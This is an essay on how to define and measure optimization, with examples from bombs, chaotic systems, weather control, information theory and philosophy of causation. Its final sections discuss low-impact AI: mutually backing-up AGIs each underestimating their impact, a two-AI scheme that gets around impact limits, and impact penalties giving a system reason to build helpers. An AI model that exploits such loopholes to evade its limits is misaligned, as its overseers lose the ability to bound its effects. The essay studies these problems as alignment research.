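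Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap because he also requires that a description in terms of goals work better than any plainer one, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is plainer. Filan accepts that this excludes the cap but is uncomfortable with the requirement. He thinks a program that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict by reading its code, should still count as an optimizer.

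So Filan offers a second case, the liver, which has no simple mechanical description. Without a liver, Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much. The liver therefore passes the test for maximizing that balance, but it makes more sense to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

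A reader suggested that passing the test shows only that a system is the product of an optimizer, as bottle caps and livers arguably are. The reply was that the Earth's crust would then be the product of something that maximizes the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without a crust. The definition also excludes some real optimizers, such as the toy steerer with a backup.

### Looking at the workings

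Filan concludes that whether a system optimizes depends on how it works internally. Gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction raises a score, counts as optimization because one can see that each step improves the score a little. This view also has a practical motive, since people would like to recognize a dangerous optimizer from its code, and a test based on its effects requires running it first.

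Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) build on the bottle cap example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The cap has a purpose, because a person searched through possible tools and chose it, but it has no goal of its own. The same is true of a bomb and of most plants, which carry out routines that evolution selected.

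Requiring an optimizer to search internally may exclude too much. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human go players, contains a "policy network" that picks a move directly from the position. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that this network plays at a high level even without the program's search through future moves. Nothing in it obviously searches, yet it reliably gets to winning positions. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them. Filan later wrote that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had produced a definition that identifies optimizers by their mechanism.

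Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature, because many different mechanisms can serve the same goal.

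The experiment is weak evidence against Filan, because networks that only sort data points contain no search to find, and telling two tasks apart is a different problem from telling whether a system optimizes. One of their thought experiments is more troubling. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be heading for cheese although nothing inside it represents cheese. Someone who examined its workings could learn that it steers, but not fully what it steers toward.

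Another way to exclude the cap, proposed by a reader of Filan's post, is to require that an optimizer achieve its result in a much larger set of circumstances, including hostile ones. The reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, which humans could not expect to remove. An ordinary cap holds the water only while it is screwed on, and does nothing to get back on once somebody removes it.

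This captures something important, but another reader asked how to count the circumstances and how much weight to give each, since boulders outperform people at many tasks, such as staying in one place. *The ground of optimization* defines optimizing systems by their tendency to evolve toward a predictable target. Bombs are an awkward case for this definition, because a bomb flattens a city however its streets are arranged.

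### Goals named after the fact

All these tests require someone to specify the goal. Someone who picks the rubble as the target after seeing it can give the toy bomb its full 10 bits. Watching the system for longer doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. One could write down a goal that values the holes in those proportions, but the commenter says that measuring the ball's power against a goal taken from its own behavior is circular.

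Fixing the ranking beforehand solves the problem for coin flips and butterflies but not for bombs, because a bomb's results are predictable. Anyone can rank rubble first, set off the bomb and score 10 bits.

A second remedy, which Yudkowsky gave for coin flips, is to subtract the bits needed to specify the goal from the score. Specifying one of the toy world's 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits, so if somebody names the target after a single explosion, the score falls to zero. But a second identical bomb adds another 10 bits, and the goal's bits are subtracted only once. After five explosions, the net score is 40 bits.

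We don't need goals to explain a bomb's effects, because a mechanical description predicts them just as well. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants to come up heads predicts nothing more than saying that it always does. Yudkowsky thinks that explaining a system by its goals works better than explaining it mechanically when, after disturbing it, we can't predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If someone closes a road, for example, we may struggle to guess which detour a commuter will take, but we can easily guess that the commuter will get home.

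It is also hard to predict where each brick will land after an explosion, but easy to predict that there will be rubble. Rubble is a broad outcome, because bricks can lie in a heap in vastly more ways than they can form a building. The toy world obscures this because it lists the bomb's result as a single outcome.

Orseau and colleagues turn the contest between descriptions into a calculation. They describe a system either as a "device", meaning a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an "agent" that pursues some goal more or less competently. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

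P(agent | behavior) = A ÷ (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behavior, and D is the same for the device descriptions. A falling stone is a device. The hypothesis that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws do. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network looks like an agent, because describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights and "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

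The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices were about 10¹⁴ rules for choosing the next move based on the previous move and the cell ahead. Some paths, such as following the walls, fit a device better, and others fit an agent better. The triangle could switch goals and still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

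The verdict depends heavily on which descriptions are available. Suppose a hockey puck slides 20 squares in a straight line into the red balloon. The paper's general formulas give a probability above 95% that the puck is an agent, because reaching the red balloon is one of only four possible goals, while the device model has to learn from the run itself that the puck keeps going straight. A physicist would include "things keep sliding" among the device descriptions from the start, which would lower that probability. Launching the puck from a different square would also expose the mistake, because the puck would miss the balloon.

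### Kosoy's simplicity condition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, builds the charge for the goal and the rival description into one formula in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The formula scores a *policy* π, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. K(x) stands for the length of the shortest program that produces x. The score is

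g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here U is a candidate goal, and M describes the beliefs about the world that the policy is assumed to act on. The minimum is taken over every policy π′ that achieves the goal at least as well as π, given those beliefs. A system therefore scores high if there is a simple goal that only complicated policies can achieve as well as the system does.

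The bomb scores about zero, even if someone names rubble as the goal in advance, because the policy "explode" achieves that goal and is just as short. The bottle cap scores about zero for the same reason. A contrived goal doesn't raise the score either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a brick perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a brick, but a goal that rewards exactly what π does takes about as long to write down as π itself, so subtracting the goal's length leaves about zero.

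The liver is less clear, because no simple policy does a liver's job. But interpreting it as maximizing a bank balance requires beliefs about how digestion leads to a salary, which take a long description. Interpreting it as keeping the body healthy takes a shorter one, so the formula should favor that interpretation. Readers of Filan's post proposed much the same answer.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also states that no policy can score much above its complexity, which is why Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits of a policy's description that contribute to its agency. One objection is that the formula ignores running time. A short program can play perfect chess, given unlimited time, by trying every line of play, so the formula would seem to give an excellent chess program a low score. Kosoy says the measure will eventually need a different notion of complexity, and an earlier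 version counted computing time and memory as well as length.

No program can compute K exactly for every input, so nobody can calculate these scores for real systems. A high score also may not identify a single goal. Kosoy expects no natural way to assign a goal to a rock, but thinks there may be one for a strongly agentic policy. Kosoy's first formal conjecture to that effect was false as stated, though other versions might be true.

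### Whether having a goal depends on a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of this kind can avoid arbitrary choices. In their account, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four requirements depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

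Abel and colleagues start from the fact that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires an extra principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

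Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and note that the same behavior often fits all three. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system rather than a property the system has by itself.

The argument shows that we must choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also say it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. Kosoy's simplicity condition is one principle for choosing a frame. It is partly arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language. But changing the language shifts the score by a limited amount, which could change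 the verdict on a thermostat but would hardly matter for a system that scores in the millions.

For bombs, the most useful part of the argument is about boundaries and where actions originate. Abel and colleagues consider a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could say that the wall performs the action of falling, but the action originates in the ball and its operator. They also use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer can likewise draw the boundary around a bomb alone or include the people who drop it.

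### Who aims a dropped bomb

A map is divided into 1,024 equal squares, one of which contains a factory. A bomb flattens whichever square it lands on. A crew that released it at random would hit the factory once in 1,024 times, so a crew that always hits the factory shows 10 bits of optimization power toward a target named before takeoff. The planners chose the target, and the crew and the bombsight steered the bomb to it. The crew would show the same 10 bits if they always hit the factory with a sack of flour, because the bits measure accuracy rather than damage.

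The bomb supplies the destruction, and it can do so because its designers searched for something that would explode, much as somebody once searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle. A guided bomb also takes over part of the crew's work. It compares its position with stored coordinates and moves its fins to reduce the difference, so it does some steering itself, roughly at the level of a thermostat, but people still choose the coordinates. An asteroid that hit the same factory could do far more damage, though nobody would have chosen the factory as its target.

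## Steering a chaotic system: a selector joined to an amplifier

In the bombing example, the crew aimed the bomb, which caused the destruction. Similarly, a chaotic system can amplify the choices of a *selector*, a process that picks among options based on their outcomes. A selector too weak to move much by itself could then cause a large effect that it chose, which raises the question of how much of the optimization to attribute to the selector and how much to the chaotic system.

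### Ten digits for ten bits

The doubling map allows an exact calculation of optimization power. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is split into 1,024 equal intervals, and a controller has to bring the state at step 30 into one particular interval. It may nudge the starting number only once, by less than 2⁻³⁰. Thirty doublings remove the first 30 binary digits, so digits 31 to 40 determine which interval the state would reach without a nudge. A controller that can read those ten digits works out the distance from that interval to the target, divides it by 2³⁰, and adds the result to the starting number. This always brings the state into the target interval. Without a nudge, the chance would be 1 in 1,024, so the controller exerts 10 bits of optimization power.

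A controller that reads only digits 31 to 37 can narrow the landing place to eight neighboring intervals. It can then nudge the system so that this range covers the target, which gives it a 1 in 8 chance of a hit. Each further digit it reads doubles that chance. A controller that reads none of these digits has a 1 in 1,024 chance whatever it does, because a nudge chosen without them moves every possible landing place by the same distance, as the butterfly's flap did.

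The amplifier contributes nothing to the ten bits. A controller strong enough to wait until step 30 and push the state across the whole range would still need ten binary digits, the first ten of the state at that step. If it acts at the start instead, the doubling map lets it push a billion times more gently, but it has to measure the state a billion times more finely, to about one part in a trillion instead of one part in a thousand.

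Noise makes this trade-off worse. If an unpredictable disturbance of 2⁻³⁵ occurs just after the controller has acted, it grows to 1/32 by step 30, which is 32 times the width of the target. Measuring the starting number more accurately doesn't prevent this, so the controller has to keep measuring the system and correcting it.

One way to use blind nudges is to rewind a simulation and rerun it. Finkel (2026), in *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, studies the tent map, a close relative of the doubling map, as a model of extreme weather. An "extreme" is a state in the top 1/512 (2⁻⁹) of the range, and a run of 65,536 steps produced 128 of them. Finkel goes back a few steps before each one, adds small random nudges, and reruns the simulation to get new versions of the event. The nudges can be blind because the first run has already selected the starting points. With nudges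 of about 2⁻¹⁴, the best lead time is 14 − 9 = 5 steps, the time a nudge takes to grow to the size of the target. Later nudges give near copies of the original event, and earlier ones often lose the extreme.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

Repeated small corrections can keep a chaotic system on a repeating path. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced the standard method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one. These orbits are unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but it eventually wanders close to each. The operator picks a useful orbit and waits for the system to come near it. The controller then slightly changes one adjustable setting, in proportion to the system's distance from the orbit, so that the next pass falls on a path that leads to the orbit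 naturally. It measures and adjusts again on each later pass. The method needs no equations for the system, because the operator can learn from past data where the orbits are and how the system reacts to changes in the setting.

A controller limited to smaller adjustments has to wait longer for the system to come close enough to control. The paper's test case is the Hénon map, which updates two numbers at each step. For this map, the paper's formula implies that halving the largest allowed adjustment makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. Occasional strong noise can knock the system off its orbit, and it then wanders until it comes close enough to control again.

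Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage because a chaotic system offers many orbits to choose from, while small adjustments barely change a system that has settled into one stable cycle. By the end of 1990, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will.

The goal in Miyoshi and Sun's *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022) was closer to weather control. Lorenz's three-variable model traces a path with two wings. It circles in one for a while, then jumps to the other at irregular times, and the controller had to keep it in one wing. The controller received only noisy measurements of the state, every 8 steps (a circuit of a wing takes about 75), and ran three forecasts. If any of them jumped, it compared a forecast that jumped with one that stayed and used the difference to choose the direction of its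 nudges.

With nudges of 0.05, about 3.5% of the typical measurement error, the model stayed in its wing for 8,000 steps in 39 runs out of 40. Nudges of 0.02 were too weak and succeeded in only 2 runs. Nudges of 0.5, larger than the model's own movement in one step, succeeded in 21. Miyoshi and Sun found randomly chosen nudges ineffective. Control also rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about 2.5 circuits, and a jump takes about 2.3 circuits on average to develop. The amplifier was the same throughout, so success depended on how well the controller could predict where its nudges would lead.

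### Steering simulated weather

Attempts to control real storms are older than the theory. Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1981, seeded hurricanes with silver iodide and never established a robust effect. Unlike recent simulations, it didn't try to exploit sensitivity to small disturbances.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated a tropical cyclone and let a controller remove water vapor near the sea surface. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller used imperfect measurements and 100 one-hour forecasts to decide where to act. It aimed to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tested six versions of the controller, each allowed to act in fewer places than the last. The first five weakened the storm by similar amounts, and the most restricted one failed.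 The useful places were about 250 kilometers from the center, near strong thunderstorms.

The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometers, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But the intervention within that area is large, corresponding to a cut in evaporation of roughly 25 to 50 percent. The controller also used the same computer model that generated the storm, so its model of the physics was perfect, and the experiment covered only one idealized storm. The researchers say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable.

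A harder problem is that weather flows in from outside the controlled area. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long a controller can keep one region close to a chosen path:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) E_in ÷ (b E_out)].

Here λ is the rate at which differences from the path grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them inside, and b is how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the initial differences inside and outside. Because of the logarithm, doubling the strength of an already strong controller adds only about as much time as the outside differences take to double.

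Sawada tested this on 100 pairs of runs of a simplified chaotic equation. Controls spread over the whole domain could hold the system to the path. When confined to one region, the same controls worked only briefly, though how long they worked varied greatly between pairs. Sawada concludes that choosing the target matters as much as designing the controls. The best targets differ from the weather's natural course only inside the controlled region.

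A selector also needs an accurate model of its amplifier. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) took 219 episodes of extreme rain from 2022 and searched for small changes in temperature and wind that would reduce the rain 12 hours later in GenCast, an AI weather model. A technique borrowed from attacks on AI forecasts scored best, making the rain almost vanish. In some cases it did so with no effect on neighboring regions, which is physically unrealistic. It exploited flaws in GenCast and changed only the forecast. The paper's own method, which keeps the altered weather close to patterns that GenCast learned from real data, reduced the rain less and moved some of it to neighboring regions.

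A search can also select for a large effect without specifying which one. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) looks for the small starting change that most increases the error in an AI model's forecast of Typhoon Chanthu, and the change it finds moves the forecast track markedly westward. This is useful for studying forecast errors, but keeping the typhoon away from a particular city would require a different search. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes that kind of steering under the name "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", although its simple model leaves out the physical means needed to do it, such as cloud seeding.

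### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

The exchange of ten digits for ten bits is an instance of a general limit, which Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, state in terms of entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are:

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over all outcomes x.

It is 10 bits when 1,024 outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one outcome is certain. A blind controller, one that acts without looking at the system, may be able to reduce entropy by some amount. A controller that looks first can do better, but only up to a limit:

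ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I.

ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same actions. I is the number of bits that the controller's choice of action shares with the system's starting state, which measures how much the controller has learned. Each bit learned can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction that the best blind controller could achieve. In the doubling map, nudges only rearrange the 1,024 landing places, so ΔH_blind is 0. A controller that reads ten digits reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 0, which is the largest reduction the limit allows.

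The proof in the longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, groups the cases by the controller's action. Within each group the controller always does the same thing, so it can do no better than a blind controller that starts with only those cases. Looking has already made the average entropy within the groups I bits lower than the entropy of all the cases together, and the action can lower it by at most ΔH_blind more. Merging the groups cannot bring the entropy below that average.

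This argument works only if ΔH_blind is the maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones much more favorable than the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses the example of a lock to show why. A computer holds a string of five bits, and the controller submits its own. The result is 00000 if the strings match and a random string other than 00000 if they don't.

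Suppose the computer's string is one of two, with equal odds. With one bit of information, the controller knows which it is and can make the result certain. A blind controller has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. From this start, a single bit of information makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because its blind controller may start with a string that is already certain. The entropy then stays at 0, so ΔH_blind is 0 and the sighted controller can reduce entropy by at most 1 bit, which it does.

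Blind control cannot hold a chaotic system in a small region when every available action stretches the differences between states. If each step stretches these differences by a factor of 2^λ on average, it adds λ bits of entropy until the states fill the range. Holding the system there therefore requires at least λ new bits of information per step, or one binary digit for the doubling map. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this kind of control by applying the method of Ott and colleagues to the logistic map, another simple chaotic formula. While the controller was on, from steps 50 to 150, the state stayed near 0.7355. The erratic motion returned as soon as they switched it off.

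The bound concerns only how narrow the range of outcomes becomes, not where that range lies. The toy bomb reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 0 without any information, because exploding is a blind action that always leads to the same outcome. A controller needs information only to do better than blind control, and even then information isn't sufficient, because the controller can ignore it or use it badly.

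### A password worth a million bits

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a similar rule holds for steering, so that a system that observes some number of additional bits can perform at most that many additional bits of optimization. Wentworth measures optimization by giving the system a random goal and calculating how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. A system that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes on request scores 10 bits. The bomb scores 0 because it produces the same outcome whatever the goal.

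Observing a few bits can let a controller steer by many more, as Wentworth showed with a counterexample that grew out of readers' attempts. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but it is protected by a random 50-bit password. The controller submits a guess together with a message, and the channel outputs the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise. A blind controller guesses right once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so it gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while a controller that has seen the password gets all million bits through. A longer message would increase this gain without requiring the controller to observe any more than the same 50 bits.

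This doesn't conflict with the Touchette–Lloyd bound, which limits how much a controller can reduce the outcome's entropy but not how many outcomes it can choose among. With a blind controller, the outcome is almost certainly a zero, so its entropy is already about as low as it can get, and the password doesn't reduce it further. The password does let the controller choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes.

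The baselines also differ. Wentworth compares a controller that has seen the password with a blind one facing the same unknown password. Touchette and Lloyd would let the blind controller start from its most favorable case, in which the password is already certain, so seeing it would give no advantage.

By Wentworth's measure, the doubling map still gives one bit of optimization per bit observed, since a blind controller scores 0 and one that reads ten binary digits scores 10. The channel's exchange rate is so high because someone built a lock into it and put a great deal behind that lock. The controller also needs a million bits' worth of preferences to get that rate, and one that only wants to send a yes or a no gets one bit out of the channel.

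The controller's knowledge of how the channel works should arguably count too, but it can be stated briefly. A list of where each bit goes would be longer than the message, but the rule "if the password matches, copy the message" is equivalent and takes only a few words. Laws of nature are compact in the same way, which is how knowing the right catalyst for making ammonia let chemists produce fertilizer on an enormous scale.

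### Launch codes, switches and the people who build them

A launch code lets its holder fire nuclear missiles. The holder is the selector and the missiles are the amplifier. Replacing each in turn shows which determines the target. If someone with different enemies takes over the code, the missiles hit a different city, and if the new holder doesn't want war, the missiles aren't launched. If engineers replace the nuclear warheads with conventional ones, the missiles hit the same city but do less damage. By this test, the selector determines the target and the amplifier determines the scale of the damage.

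The test is fair only if the selector can adapt. Suppose someone replaces the doubling map with one that triples the number at each step. A selector that still divides by 2³⁰ will miss the target interval. A selector that learns of the change can divide by 3³⁰ and reach the same interval, so the selector is the part of the system that aims at the target.

With a plain switch, by contrast, replacing the amplifier changes the target. For example, one button might open all 20 doors in a building when pressed and close them all when released. The doors could form 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, but whoever uses the button can choose only between two. If an electrician rewires the button to open only the odd-numbered doors, the same press produces a new pattern.

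This supports the view that whoever built the switch did most of the optimizing. The wiring cut 2²⁰ patterns down to two, which is 19 bits, and the press adds 1 bit. This accounting is sound if we measure the builder's bits against a default of unwired doors and the user's against a default of a building that already has the button. Without stated defaults, we could keep tracing the optimization further back, for example to whoever trained the electrician.

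Missiles are a similar case. Engineers and planners do nearly all the narrowing of possible outcomes before anyone enters a code. If a faulty sensor set off a launch, the missiles would still fly to the cities the planners had chosen. A president who picks one of 16 prepared plans narrows the outcomes by another 4 bits. Yet the president's counterfactual impact is immense, because that choice determines whether a city survives.

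The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, explained in 1956 how a weak selector can use a machine to select strongly. He began with an analogy to energy. One stoker shoveling coal keeps a whole factory running, though medieval engineers could have argued that no machine puts out more work than a person puts in. The stoker's muscles move the coal, and the energy in the coal moves the wheels. Each stage conserves energy, but the second involves far more of it.

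Ashby, who saw selection as central to intelligence, thought it could also work in two stages. A person chooses a machine and a test, and the machine runs through possibilities until one passes. If one setting in a million passes, the machine needs about a million trials and provides about 20 bits of selection toward a goal that the person may have stated in a single sentence. The method of Ott and colleagues is somewhat similar, since the chaotic system supplies the trials as it wanders, and the controller waits until the system comes close enough to the orbit.

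As before, replacing each part of Ashby's machine shows what that part does. Changing the test changes the target. A slower machine reaches the same target later, and one that stops after a thousand trials nearly always misses it. So the person sets the target, and the machine does most of the selection needed to reach it. This selection starts when the person walks away, whereas in the building with 20 doors most of it was over before anyone touched the button.

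## Strong optimizers whose removal changes nothing

Replacing a system's parts one at a time, as with the missiles and Ashby's machine, shows what each part does only if nothing else would do the same job in its place. The toy steerer with a backup always hit its target, yet removing it did not change any run.

The same pattern appears in Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Black wants Jones to do something and waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him do it, using a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides in favor for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this played no part in why he acted, and Frankfurt concludes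 that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

Frankfurt also describes milder cases, in which someone threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does what he has already decided to do. In one, Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. In another, he acts on his own decision, although the threat alone would have been enough to make him act. Frankfurt argues that Jones's responsibility depends on what actually led him to act.

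### The player with a champion behind them

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* applies this idea about responsibility to optimization. Filan imagines playing Go well, working out where each move leads and choosing the moves that make a win more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo is secretly watching, and will take over if Filan dies, vanishes or starts playing terrible moves.

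Suppose Filan wins 70% of games against a certain opponent, Shin would win 99%, and random moves would win one game in a million. Removing or scrambling Filan then raises the chance of a win by 29 percentage points, so the absent-or-scrambled definition classifies Filan as optimizing to lose.

Optimization power is a more sensible measure here. A win has a default probability of one in a million, so it scores about 20 bits, and a loss scores 0. Filan's average is about 14 bits, and Shin's would be 19.7. The removal test measures only the gap between the two players, so its result depends on the strength of Shin, who never plays. If a beginner were the substitute instead, removing Filan would lower the chance of winning, even though Filan's play would be the same.

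A reader of Filan's post objected that a player who only wanted their side to win should let Shin play, so playing on is a failure to optimize for that goal. The reader would say that the player has a different goal, such as winning unaided or having fun. To avoid counting every action as optimal for some goal, the reader would accept only simple goals, as in Kosoy's formula.

The reader admits that this leaves a problem, because the player doesn't know Shin is there. A second example makes the problem worse. Alice has always lived in a room with one button, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings and presses it often, so a naive interpretation of her behavior implies that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this, we have to judge her choices by the worlds she had reason to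 think she was in. That requires either giving all agents the same starting beliefs, which makes anyone who started with different ones look foolish, or finding a way to extract an agent's own beliefs, which the reader regards as the core problem.

The objection is right about a player who knows Shin is available and refuses to let Shin play instead. It is much weaker against Filan's example, where the player chooses only among moves. Filan thinks *The ground of optimization*, which defines optimization by a system's tendency to reach a target despite disturbances, handles the case correctly, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker.

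### Why a removal can change nothing

Impact and optimization power are both close to zero when an outcome would almost certainly happen anyway. Someone who beats a drum before every dawn to bring up the sun would get a sunrise without the drum, so the drumming has no impact on it. The drumming also has almost no optimization power, because if the default probability of a sunrise is 0.999999, a sunrise scores only about a millionth of a bit.

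A system has low counterfactual impact but many bits of optimization when another optimizer is ready to bring about the same target, as Shin and the toy steerer's backup are. The target is then *redundantly secured*, meaning that it would still come about if any one of the systems pursuing it disappeared.

An optimizer can also build its own backup. The founder of a company might train a successor who could run it just as well if the founder left tomorrow. The measured impact then depends on the date of the removal. If the toy steerer had built its backup itself, removing the steerer afterwards would have an impact of 0, while removing it before it built the backup would remove both machines and have an impact of 0.996. An earlier date doesn't raise the impact in the Shin example, because Shin learned Go without Filan. Measuring impact from the later date would also give a system that is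 penalized for its impact a reason to build helpers.

To tell the sunrise apart from the other two cases, we have to decide whether the thing that would have produced the result is an optimizer. Shin is an optimizer and the Earth's rotation isn't, but a hillside that funnels every loose stone into the same gully is harder to classify. Standby optimizers are also easy to miss because they do nothing while everything goes well.

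### The problem of the backup AGI

Two systems can be each other's backups. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes two AGIs (artificial general intelligences) with the same task. They normally split the work, but if one fails, the other does all of it. Each estimates its impact by asking what would happen if it did nothing. In that case the other AGI would do almost exactly the same things, so each concludes that it has almost no impact, although together they may change a great deal. The article credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing the problem.

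Adding up the separate impacts does not give the joint impact. The separate impacts of the toy steerer and its backup add up to 0, but their joint impact is 0.996. The separate impacts of a hundred such machines would also add up to 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worry more generally that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. In the backup case, each machine would then estimate its impact as if it were alone, which brings the figure back to 0.996. They call this a patch for one problem and say it doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

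The paper also uses the same kind of indifference to get a large impact on purpose. An asteroid is approaching Earth, and a laser could deflect it if given the right coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to provide them, since saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes very little. Bob likewise cares only about worlds in which Alice is switched off. Both answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid.

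The scheme is fragile. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as though the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined. A reader of an earlier version, the forum post *high impact from low impact*, objected that Alice must assign some probability to the right y-coordinate arriving in another way.

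Even if the laser works, it shows a limit of the patch. Alice's real impact is enormous, because the asteroid hits without the x-coordinate, but assuming Bob is off gives an estimate of nearly zero. Ignoring the other system therefore corrects the estimate for backups but makes it wrong for partners who need each other. A machine cannot choose the right assumption without information about which arrangement it is in.

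### Preemption and overdetermination

Redundant causes are a problem for the many philosophers who define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills the dictator, and B sees A pull the trigger and holds fire. A caused the death, yet if A had done nothing, B would have shot instead. This is *preemption*, in which either of two causes would have been enough, but one operates and keeps the other from operating. In *overdetermination*, both causes run to completion, as when two bullets arrive at once. The steerer with a standby backup is a case of preemption.

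David Lewis's 1973 theory handles the assassins case by breaking it into steps. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. No such chain leads from B to the death. But this works only if the backup drops out before the main process finishes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. The shattering never depends on Suzy's rock while it is in the air, because Billy's is right behind it. The same is true of Filan's game for as long as Shin could still step in and save it.

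One response is to describe the effect in finer detail. Without Suzy's throw, Billy would have broken the bottle slightly later, so one could call that a different shattering and say that the actual one depended on Suzy's throw. Lewis declined to do this as a general policy, because if a full stomach made a poison act more slowly, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death.

Critics of Frankfurt make a similar move, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, such as a twitch of the face. Jones could have given that sign, so he had a small alternative. These replies are right that the actual route differs from the backup route. But someone measuring a Go player's impact on who wins should leave out the difference between Filan's win and Shin's.

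Lewis's later theory, which defines causes by influence, distinguishes the working steerer from its idle copy. If the steerer had picked a different one of the top four outcomes, the result would have changed, while a small change to the idle copy would have changed nothing. But the encyclopedia notes that Billy's throw also influences the shattering if we imagine it happening early enough to beat Suzy's. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, so he needs a way to measure the size of a change.

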